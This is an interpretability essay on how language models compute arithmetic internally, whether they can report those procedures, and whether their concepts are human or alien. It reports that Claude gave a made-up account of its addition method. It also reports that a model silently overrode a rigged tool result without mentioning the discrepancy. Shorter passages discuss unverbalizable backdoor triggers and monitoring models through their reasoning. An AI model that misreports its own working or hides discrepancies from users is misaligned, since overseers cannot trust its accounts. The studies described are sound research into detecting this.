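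A verbal rule describes a neuron in a few words, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for the 4,587 neurons they fitted. However, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance when these formulas replaced the neurons' real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues switched neurons off, which shows that the neurons matter but not that the rules describe them well enough to replace them. A fairer comparison would replace each neuron with a switch that is on when its rule applies and off when it doesn't. If the model could still add, the rules would contain what it needs. If it could not, the amplitudes, phases and partial responses that the rules leave out would be part of how it adds.

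## Can a model, or a tool that reads it, report such a computation?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. On the first path, the researchers found features that respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and point to a sum near 92. On the second, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 points to a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

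When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. The explanation is right that the model combines 6 with 9 to find the last digit, but they found no features for a carried 1 or a separate sum of the tens.

Ordinary English has the words for a better answer, such as "I estimated the sum at about 92 and worked out that it ends in 5." Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that people may not really know how they do mental arithmetic either.

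This is a single example, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts. It could have missed a carry, especially since a probe can read carries from a Llama model's activations.

The model reported the result correctly but the procedure incorrectly. The table contrasts the result with the procedure for three computations that researchers have traced.

| Computation | Result | Procedure |
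|---|---|---|
| Claude adds 36 and 59 | 95 | Estimate the sum, find its last digit from 6 and 9, and combine the two |
| Claude keeps track of how full a line is | 46 characters so far | Rotate the curve for the count and compare it with the curve for the line width |
| Llama finds the month six months after August | February | Add 8 and 6 on several circles, then convert 14 into a month |

### Which words an activation makes likely

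*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a model's activations the model can put into words. An existing tool, the logit lens, reads an earlier layer's activation as if it came from the final layer. This works only if both layers encode information in the same directions, which is often not the case for early layers. The paper therefore introduces the Jacobian lens, which converts the earlier activation to the final layer's encoding before reading it.

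A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation h at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged this table over many positions in 1,000 samples of text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all samples

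lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the table the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token. Norm rescales the activation before this step, as the model normally would, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities afterward. The lens therefore produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and that, on average, raising the first by 0.1 raised the later score of "forty" by 0.3, while raising the second by 0.1 lowered that score by 0.1. The lens vector for "forty" would then be (3, −1). Without the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) would give "forty" a score of 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

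In a single text, an activation can affect what the model outputs for reasons specific to that text. Averaging these effects over many texts leaves the directions that generally make the model more likely to output a certain word, immediately or later.

Every token has a lens vector at every layer. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a combination of enough lens vectors could match any activation. The researchers therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives readable words only from about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token.

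Although the J-space is a small part of the activation, it largely controls what the model reports. The researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equal component along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

To check that this was not true of every direction related to a concept, they measured activations for concepts without using the lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength.

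The lens can also show intermediate results that the model never writes. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Across successive layers, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, and finally 49. Patching experiments confirmed that these values mattered at about the same layers. In another test, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" before it showed any numbers.

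None of these words describes how the model got from 21 to 42. The lens produces an unordered list of single tokens, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot show how the concepts are related. Even if a model represented a complete account of its own procedure, the lens would show only isolated words from it.

### Using a count without naming it

Line-breaking tests whether a model can report a value it usually stores geometrically. Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the number of characters on a line as a position on a twisting curve. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar task to find out when such a count appears as a word in the lens. They gave the model short passages with line breaks and asked it to continue the passage, state how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number.

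They also replaced the lens vector for each number in the forties with the vector for the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the result for one passage.

| Task | Number words in the lens | Answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right place | Breaks it at the same place |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
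| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact swap would have changed 46 to 66, so the model's answer was off by one. Across eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, and the swap changed its answers to the two questions but not its line breaks.

The model therefore has the information it needs in all three cases, but turns it into a number word only when the task requires one. In the question about the first letter, the model never writes the number, but the word still appears in the lens because a later step needs it.

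The lack of an effect on line breaks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the lens contains no number words, the swap has almost nothing to change. A second experiment avoids this problem by using passages in languages such as Spanish, for which the name of the language appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish. So a word can be present in the J-space while the model does the task by other means.

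These experiments show that a model can report a value it also represents in another form, but not how it converts one form into the other. The researchers say they have not worked out what brings a representation into the J-space. The conversion of a position on the curve into the word "forty-six" remains unexplained, as does Llama's conversion of 14 into February. The model also reports only the count and does not mention a curve or a rotation.

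### Why number words respond weakly

If a model did arithmetic with the same representations it uses to name numbers, replacing the lens vector for one number word with the vector for another should change the results of its calculations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this kind of swap on countries, months, animals and number words. For example, replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" should change the capital, language and continent the model gives in three different sentences.

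Across 192 trials, the intended answer came first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Before the swap, the activations also had less in common with the lens vectors for number words than with those for any other category.

The researchers offer two explanations. The model may compute with small whole numbers outside the J-space. Or its working representation of a small number may be verbalizable but not match the lens vector for the corresponding word, because the lens has only one direction per token.

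Both explanations fit what researchers have found about circles. In GPT-J, a number's position on the helix depends on nine directions, and the lens vector for "seven" need not capture the angles on all of the circles. A direct test would change a number's position on its circles and its lens vector separately in the same model. If the results of calculations followed the circles while the number the model named followed the lens vector, the two codes would serve different functions. Even then, the model might be able to verbalize the code on the circles in a way that single-token vectors don't capture.

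The J-space seems to matter when a problem has several steps. The researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. This damaged performance on school mathematics word problems much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working. One possible explanation is that single steps run largely outside the J-space, but the model uses it to pass results from one step to the next. The experiment does not establish this, because word problems also require the model to understand the text.

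### Turning whole activations into text

A list of single words is a poor way to describe an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe activations in full sentences.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The training has two stages:

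1. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize pieces of text, focusing on what a model would need for predicting the next words. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
2. They then trained both parts together. The verbalizer earned a higher reward when the reconstructor came closer to the original activation.

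They measured success by the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The first stage reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because the measure uses squared distances, a score of 0.8 means the typical error is still about 45% of an activation's typical distance from the average.

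The researchers found little sign that the descriptions were a code that only the reconstructor could decode. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly. The researchers could also change the model's output by editing the descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

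In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. A separate tracing method supported this, finding features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model read the problem. The descriptions therefore revealed a hidden result and roughly when the model had computed it, but not how.

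Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes what an activation contains at one point but does not reveal the geometry of the representations or the algorithm the model uses.

The descriptions also contain many false details, which the researchers call confabulations. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. General themes were right more often than specific details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

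### What the missing variance can and cannot show

Text recovered at most 80% of an activation's variance in this experiment, but the other 20% may also be possible to put into words. Scores were still rising with more training, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so much of what the first-stage descriptions missed could be expressed. The descriptions also had to be shorter than 500 tokens, and the reconstructor may fail to use information that the text does contain.

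Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take seriously the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect it. They call this worry speculative and say it is unclear how much it limits their method.

Recovered variance is also weak evidence that a description covers a computation. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the original model, which already converts the word for a number into a position on its circles. If the verbalizer writes "the number 37", the reconstructor may use its own weights to reproduce the position of 37 on those circles, even though the text never mentions them.

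Researchers cannot tell from the total score whether this happens. A number code that uses a few directions out of thousands may account for little of the variance, so a reconstruction that scores 0.8 could lose the circles while one that scores 0.6 keeps them. Researchers could check by comparing a number's angles in the original activation and the reconstruction. They could then put the reconstruction back into the model and see whether the model still adds correctly.

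### Whose knowledge does the text contain?

A verbalizer is a language model that has its own knowledge of how people usually add. If it can tell from an activation that the text was "36 + 59", it could rely on that knowledge and write that the model carried the 1, whether or not the model did. The verbalizer would then repeat the mistake in Claude's own explanation, although it is supposed to correct such mistakes.

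Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two earlier verbalization methods for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They call information privileged if someone can get it only by looking inside the model, and not from its input. The first method, Patchscopes, inserts one activation into a model's processing of another prompt, without extra training. The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains a model to answer questions about the activations for a whole text.

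The researchers used a standard set of questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared both methods with an ordinary model that saw the original text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of fact.

| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
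| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Looking inside the model gave no overall advantage, so success on this test cannot show that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama given only the reconstructed text did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact, and worse on the two about athletes. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering with facts stored in its own weights.

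In a further test, the verbalizer had information that the target model lacked. It often answered from its own information, as if the answers had come from the target's activations. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the other two tests provide, because they show only that the verbalizer could have ignored the target's information.

These experiments did not involve natural language autoencoders, which are trained differently. Their training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, which should discourage invented claims, but only weakly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. They also acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains.

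The danger is greater for procedures than for results. Researchers can compare a reported result, such as 491, with the model's answer and with its other activations. To check a reported procedure, they need an independent account of how the model works, and for most tasks they don't have one.

### Can a model detect changes to its own activations?

When Claude explains how it got 95, the activations from the original sum are still available, because attention heads can read from earlier positions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models can use this access. They gave three models a prompt with ten labelled tokens and added the activation pattern for a concept at one of the tokens, or at none. The text was identical each time. The model had to name the token where the pattern was added, or answer "none".

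The models named the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, versus 10% for guessing among the ten. Random changes of the same size did not produce these rates, so the models were not just detecting a large disturbance. The researchers chose the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the rates would probably be lower for other concepts.

The researchers traced the answer to two groups of attention heads. Gate heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports any change, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different position, that position became the model's most common answer.

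A model can therefore report a change in its activations that it could not have learned about from the text. But it answers only with a label, such as "6", and does not describe a procedure. The researchers had to discover the gate and router heads themselves.

Procedures should be harder for a model to report than values. Later parts of the model can read the number 46 because it is stored in an activation, but the instruction to rotate one curve and compare it with another is built into the weights, which attention heads cannot read. To describe the rotation, the model would have to infer it from the resulting values, or have learned during training how it tends to work.

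### Asking a model for a procedure it has learned

Only two of the studies described here, Anthropic's study of 36 + 59 and *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, test whether a model can report its procedure. In the second, which is more systematic, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on four tasks without letting them write out any reasoning, then asked the models to explain what they were doing.

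One of the tasks had a clear hidden step. The model saw a table that gave each Greek letter a number and another that gave each number a colour. If alpha is 7, beta is 3 and the colour for 4 is green, the correct response to "alpha, beta" is "green". The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the model had to learn to subtract the smaller number from the larger. Both tables changed with every example, so it could not memorize the answers.

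The other tasks were sorting numbers, solving chess puzzles and playing an invented game on a 4 × 4 board. In the game, a piece could capture its opponent only from a square whose row and column numbers added up to an even number. After training, the researchers asked the models to justify their moves. For every task except chess, they also asked for the rules in a separate conversation. Another language model with access to the rules graded the answers.

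The models got better at all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and the invented game did not improve, and they typically made up reasons. For example, one wrote that a move in the invented game was valid if the square between the two pieces was of the special kind, which is not one of the game's rules. Both models could explain the sorting task, though unreliably, and sometimes wrote that they had sorted the numbers alphabetically.

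Even the correct explanations may not reflect self-knowledge. Most people would guess ascending order first in a sorting task. In a version of the table task with addition instead of subtraction, a model often gave the right rule after training, but it had given the same rule about as often before training. Without that earlier test, the researchers could easily have mistaken guesses for self-knowledge.

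They also trained both models on the invented game and let them write out their reasoning first. The models learned to play, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent, and they still could not explain their moves. Throughout training, gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the rules.

The results may not apply to larger models or to skills learned in ordinary training. The models learned the tasks narrowly and often did worse on slight variations. The long training on chess also damaged their ability to write sensibly about chess. The researchers had to assume that the models used the intended steps, and they admit this assumption could be wrong. They also mention earlier work in which models trained to estimate house prices could report how much weight they had learned to give each factor. A set of weights is a simple formula, so models may be able to report some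 learned procedures.

The test also covers only the steps of a task, not how the network carries them out. An everyday procedure such as "Subtract the smaller number from the larger" would count as a correct answer whether the model subtracts by rotations on circles, by combining rules of thumb or in some other way.

In discussing these results, readers and one of the researchers considered a stricter test. A trained model would write down general rules for its task, and an untrained copy would try to follow them. If the copy succeeded, the rules would be enough to do the task, but they might not describe how the trained model does it. For example, the instructions to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens would pass this test, but Claude appears to add 36 and 59 differently.

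A better test would use interventions for which two explanations predict different results. Anthropic's researchers have already tried a similar intervention while Claude was completing a citation. The model could find the correct year, 1995, by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal began. The researchers replaced the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, and the predicted year became 1998. This result fits both explanations, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1.

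Suppose the researchers instead used a feature for numbers ending in 1 and 2 while the model added 36 and 59. If the model used the school method, the last digit would become 3 and there would be nothing to carry, so the answer would be 83. If it used the two paths they traced, the estimate would stay near 92 and the answer would be 93.

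## Does a middle category undercut the choice between human and alien?

When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it used only familiar words and described the wrong method. The formula for the network that adds modulo 113 contains quantities that nobody has a word for, yet it predicts the network's output closely. The choice between human concepts and alien abstractions obscures this difference because it places every variable on a single scale, on which variables further from our vocabulary are also harder to understand.

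### Two questions instead of one

Whether people have a word for a variable depends on their language. They understand the variable if a description or a set of examples lets them predict what the model will do in new cases, including when they change its activations. A variable can therefore be named or unnamed, and understood or not, and the computations from Llama, GPT-J and the small networks include all four combinations.

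| | People can predict its effects | People cannot yet |
|---|---|---|
| Has an ordinary name | Odd or even, in Llama's addition | The day of the week, as Llama turns it into a number |
| Has no ordinary name | The circle that turns once every 2.76 numbers, in addition modulo 113 | What GPT-J's activations hold about a number beyond the helix |

Llama's odd-even circle is the easy case, because switching off its two neurons has the effect the Clock algorithm predicts. Days of the week also have ordinary names, but researchers do not understand how Llama numbers them.

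The circle with period 2.76 has no name, but anyone with the formula can calculate its contribution for every pair of inputs. Whatever GPT-J uses besides the helix has neither a name nor a formula.

On a single line from human to alien, the day of the week would be at the human end and the circle with period 2.76 much closer to the alien end. Adding a middle category would not help, because the line would still rank the circle case, which we understand, as more foreign than the day-of-the-week case, which we don't.

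Both axes are matters of degree, and both vary from person to person. The formula for the circle, for example, means little to someone who has never studied trigonometry. The argument is also compatible with the two extremes. A variable with a common name that people understand is a human concept on anyone's account, and a variable that nobody could ever understand would be alien. The argument is only against the assumption that everything else lies between them.

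Hewitt and colleagues, who propose new words for machine concepts, draw a similar distinction between having no concise way to refer to a concept and not understanding it. They say that a new word solves only the first problem.

### Learning a concept from examples

People can also learn to understand a variable from examples, without a word or formula for it. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's activations and human chess concepts, although the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that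 people do not already have.

Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with several it rejected, and looked for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t. Here z⁺(t) is the activation at that step of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. Many directions meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions with few nonzero entries. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

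They then kept only the candidate directions that were teachable, meaning that positions selected with a direction could train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the final version's moves in other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. A direction also had to be easier to reconstruct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

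Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first tried to find AlphaZero's moves in a set of puzzles. They then studied its preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or defined any concept for them. The four found a total of 13 of 52 moves before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

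In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, which made a later queen sacrifice work. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move and an unusual pawn advance. The researchers admit it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles and two in the second four.

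This is only modest evidence that people learned the concepts. Studying AlphaZero's play may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

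If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, these belong in the same row as the circle with period 2.76, somewhere between its two columns. But the grandmasters' understanding is of a different kind, because they may recognize when a plan applies without being able to define it, while a researcher can state the circle's formula exactly. Schut and colleagues expect any description in existing words to make a new chess concept sound like old ones, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

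### Is mathematics just another human language?

People invented the notation for sines and cosines, taught it in schools and used it to describe these networks. Park (2026) calls mathematics "humanity's most precise language for structure, constraint, proof, and consequence" in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on the state of mathematics in the United States. If that is right, a variable with a short formula is already a human concept, and there is no need for a middle category.

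*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) supports this objection. It criticizes the idea that different cultures or scientific periods might think in concepts that cannot be translated into one another. Davidson pointed out that people who defend this idea keep translating the concepts they call untranslatable. Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, argued that Hopi and English could not be matched, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. By the same reasoning, researchers who explain a circle in textbook notation have shown that it is not alien.

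The objection is right that the circles are not alien, but it goes too far if any mathematical description is enough to make a variable a human concept. A network's weights are a mathematical description of everything the network does, so every variable in every network would then be a human concept, including the part of GPT-J's number code that nobody can explain.

The objector can avoid this only by requiring a description short enough for a person to follow. "Human" then means roughly what the second axis measures, which leaves open whether people have a word for the variable. That question matters in practice because a researcher who knows nothing about a network can train a probe for "odd or even", but would have no reason to train one for the remainder when 41 times a number is divided by 113.

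Davidson's own examples are compatible with such variables. One is the definition of simultaneity in relativity theory. It changed a whole area of physics, but physicists can still explain it in the language they had before. So a concept can be new to people even if they can explain it in language they already have.

### Did researchers find only what they could recognize?

Park draws a different lesson from the network that learned modular addition. He argues that researchers could decode it only because they recognized its Fourier structure. The network was also a toy model, trained on a task whose mathematics was already well understood. A network that used unfamiliar mathematics might have looked like noise, and then nobody would have published a description of it.

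This selection is clear in the evidence. Zhong and colleagues explained the networks with circular embeddings and left the more numerous others for later study. The grandmasters saw only AlphaZero concepts that had passed a filter for teachability. We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate how common understandable but unnamed variables are in large models.

The two-axis argument needs only one well-tested case to show that a variable with no everyday word can still be easy to understand, and the modular addition network is such a case. How the known cases were selected matters if someone concludes that most of what happens in a language model will turn out to have a short formula.

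A fairer test would start with a general formula and apply it to tasks outside arithmetic, where it could easily fail. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with tensor product representations, a way of storing ordered structures in a list of numbers. Each element, called a filler, has its own vector, and so does each position, called a role. The formula for a whole structure is

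W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a table. W and b then convert the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the two possible sentences give these tables:

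| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs: cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cats chase dogs: dogs | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs chase cats: cats | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs chase cats: dogs | 1 | 0 |

Simply adding the vectors for the two animals would give (1, 1) for both sentences, so the difference between them would disappear.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to networks' activations and then replaced the activations with its output. They first tried it on small recurrent networks that reverse a list of letters. When the roles counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks still got at least 99.98% of the answers right in all ten training runs. Roles that counted only from the left worked poorly. A scheme with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, did worse than the successful one with 21, so having more numbers to adjust does not by itself explain the result.

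They also tested GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logical deductions, short Python programs and changes to English sentences. When they replaced its activations for the problem with the formula's output at every layer, the model's behaviour changed little. When they edited that output to move an adjective from the subject of a sentence to the object, the model responded as if it had read the altered sentence.

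These results make it less likely that short formulas work only for clock arithmetic. They do not fully answer Park, because the researchers had to propose the roles themselves, in areas where people already know what structure to expect. The formula may fail to fit, but fitting it cannot reveal a kind of structure that nobody has thought of. Most of the roles also have ordinary descriptions, such as "the adjective that modifies the object", so the mathematics here mainly explains how a network stores things we can already name.

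### A formula for a part and an understanding of the whole

Researchers could have a formula for every circle in Llama and still not understand the model. Park writes that existing tools reveal circuits, features and scaling curves, but that "fragments are not a theory". McCoy and colleagues note a similar limit in their own work, which describes the structure of a network's activations but leaves open how the network produces them. They compare this to describing a bird's feather without explaining how feathers grow.

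Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave a reason to expect this difficulty. In his account of neural networks as models of the human mind, a familiar concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns rather than standing for something like a word. A complete, formal and precise description is therefore generally practical only in terms of units, not familiar concepts.

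The verbal labels for Llama's arithmetic neurons fit this prediction, since they omit the strength of each neuron's response. The Clock formula fits it less well, because it describes patterns across hundreds of neurons in a few lines. It is much shorter than a list of what each neuron does and much more precise than a label. It is still an idealization of the trained network, as Smolensky would expect, but its errors are small.

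Smolensky also distinguished the knowledge people share from an individual's skill. People put shared procedures into words so that beginners can follow them and others can check the results. An expert's intuition does not have to be something others can follow or check, and may have a different form. Column addition is a shared procedure, but a model that learned to add by predicting text did not have to store its method in a form it could teach.

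In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) suggest that systems of symbols, such as grammar and logic, describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while neural processes describe how they solve them. This lets us keep both kinds of description. When Llama is asked which month comes six months after August, the rules of the calendar describe the problem, and circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 describe part of its method.

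The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who calls a whole model understandable because some of its parts are. Finding more formulas would not necessarily make the whole model understandable. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand its nervous system in a meaningful way. The two axes apply to one variable or procedure at a time. AlphaZero contains familiar chess concepts alongside ones that grandmasters found unnatural, and Llama has variables in both columns of the table, so neither model is human or alien as a whole.

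### Does "alien" only mean "not yet described"?

Before Nanda and colleagues analysed their network, its circles would have belonged in the bottom right corner of the table. The same could be true of whatever GPT-J uses besides the helix. If variables leave that corner once someone studies them closely enough, the label "alien" reflects the state of research more than the model itself.

Difficult ideas can become understandable with work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. According to Park, nine mathematicians then checked the proof and translated it into language their colleagues could follow. They said that human experts had to simplify and improve the argument before other mathematicians could absorb it.

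Davidson went further and argued that a completely foreign set of concepts makes no sense. Such a set would have to belong to a language whose sentences are mostly true but impossible to translate. To say what makes a foreign sentence true, we have to state the condition in our own language, which amounts to translating it. He concluded that we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. We can make sense of smaller failures of translation, he thought, but only because we can translate most of what surrounds them. He also refused to conclude that all speakers share one set of concepts, because if we cannot make sense of two sets being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

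Philosophers still dispute this argument. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) accepts for the sake of argument that no language is untranslatable, but denies that this rules out alternative conceptual schemes. Davidson's argument also concerns speakers, whom we interpret by working out what they believe, whereas a direction in GPT-J's activations is not a sentence that anyone believes. Researchers can show that the model uses the direction by deleting or replacing it, without translating it first. His point about smaller failures does apply here, because researchers noticed that something was missing from the helix only after they had described most of the number code.

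John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives an empirical reason to expect few alien concepts. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, most physical systems affect distant things only through a small amount of summary information, and many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries. If so, AI systems will share many concepts with people because both learn about the same world.

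*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. It proves when one agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the other's. The variable has to account for the connections between different observations, and the observations have to contain enough repeated information about it. The bias of a coin is an example. If we know the bias, one long series of flips gives us no more information about another, and either series alone is enough to estimate the bias closely.

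For such variables, translation is possible in principle, although the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables. The result covers variables that summarize the world, and an intermediate step in a calculation may not be one. Networks that learned modular addition from different starting weights used different frequencies, so even networks with the same general method did not share all their variables. Language models are much more consistent in using periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but they learned from text written in decimal notation, so their consistency is weak evidence that any mind would use the same periods.

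The objection gives a good reason to attach a date to the second axis. Researchers can check whether anyone had described a computation by December 2026. Pierucci and colleagues raise the stronger possibility that nobody could ever describe it, which is much harder to support because a failed search may only mean that the researchers lacked the right mathematics.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

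If our only problem were missing words, we could add them. Hewitt and colleagues tried this by adding new words to a language model and training only the embeddings of those words. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good response, so people could use it to learn what that standard was.

They also argue that a new word can keep a familiar one from misleading researchers. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment a separate name, as a reminder that it may differ from ours. Llama's circle of months shows why this could help, since the circle does not do the adding that its name suggests.

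A later experiment shows that a word can work as an instruction to a model even when its ordinary meaning misleads people. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers trained a new word on very short, single-sentence answers, then asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like a mistake until they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe. The model replied with a few clipped words, closer in style to the training examples than its reply when asked for a single sentence. The effect partly carried over to another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro.

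The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym. They found it by putting the model's explanation back into a prompt and checking whether it produced the same behaviour, a test they call plug-in evaluation. Nobody knows how common such synonyms are, but in this case a person who judged the word only by its dictionary meaning would have rejected an explanation that worked. The test shows that the word has the right effect on the model but doesn't explain why.

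### Checking a model by reading its words

People who monitor AI systems often read a model's written reasoning, a list of words that its activations make likely, or a description that another model writes. If whether a computation can be put into words is a separate question from whether people can understand it, it isn't safe to infer from readable words that the model is thinking in human concepts, or from missing words that it is thinking in foreign ones. Both inferences assume a single scale from human to alien.

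A word may be missing from a model's J-space only because the model does not need it. Claude can break a line at the right place while no number word appears in its J-space, and researchers can still read the character count from a curve. A monitor should not treat a missing word as a sign of concealment, but it should not treat it as reassurance either, because a word could also be missing during a computation that nobody has examined.

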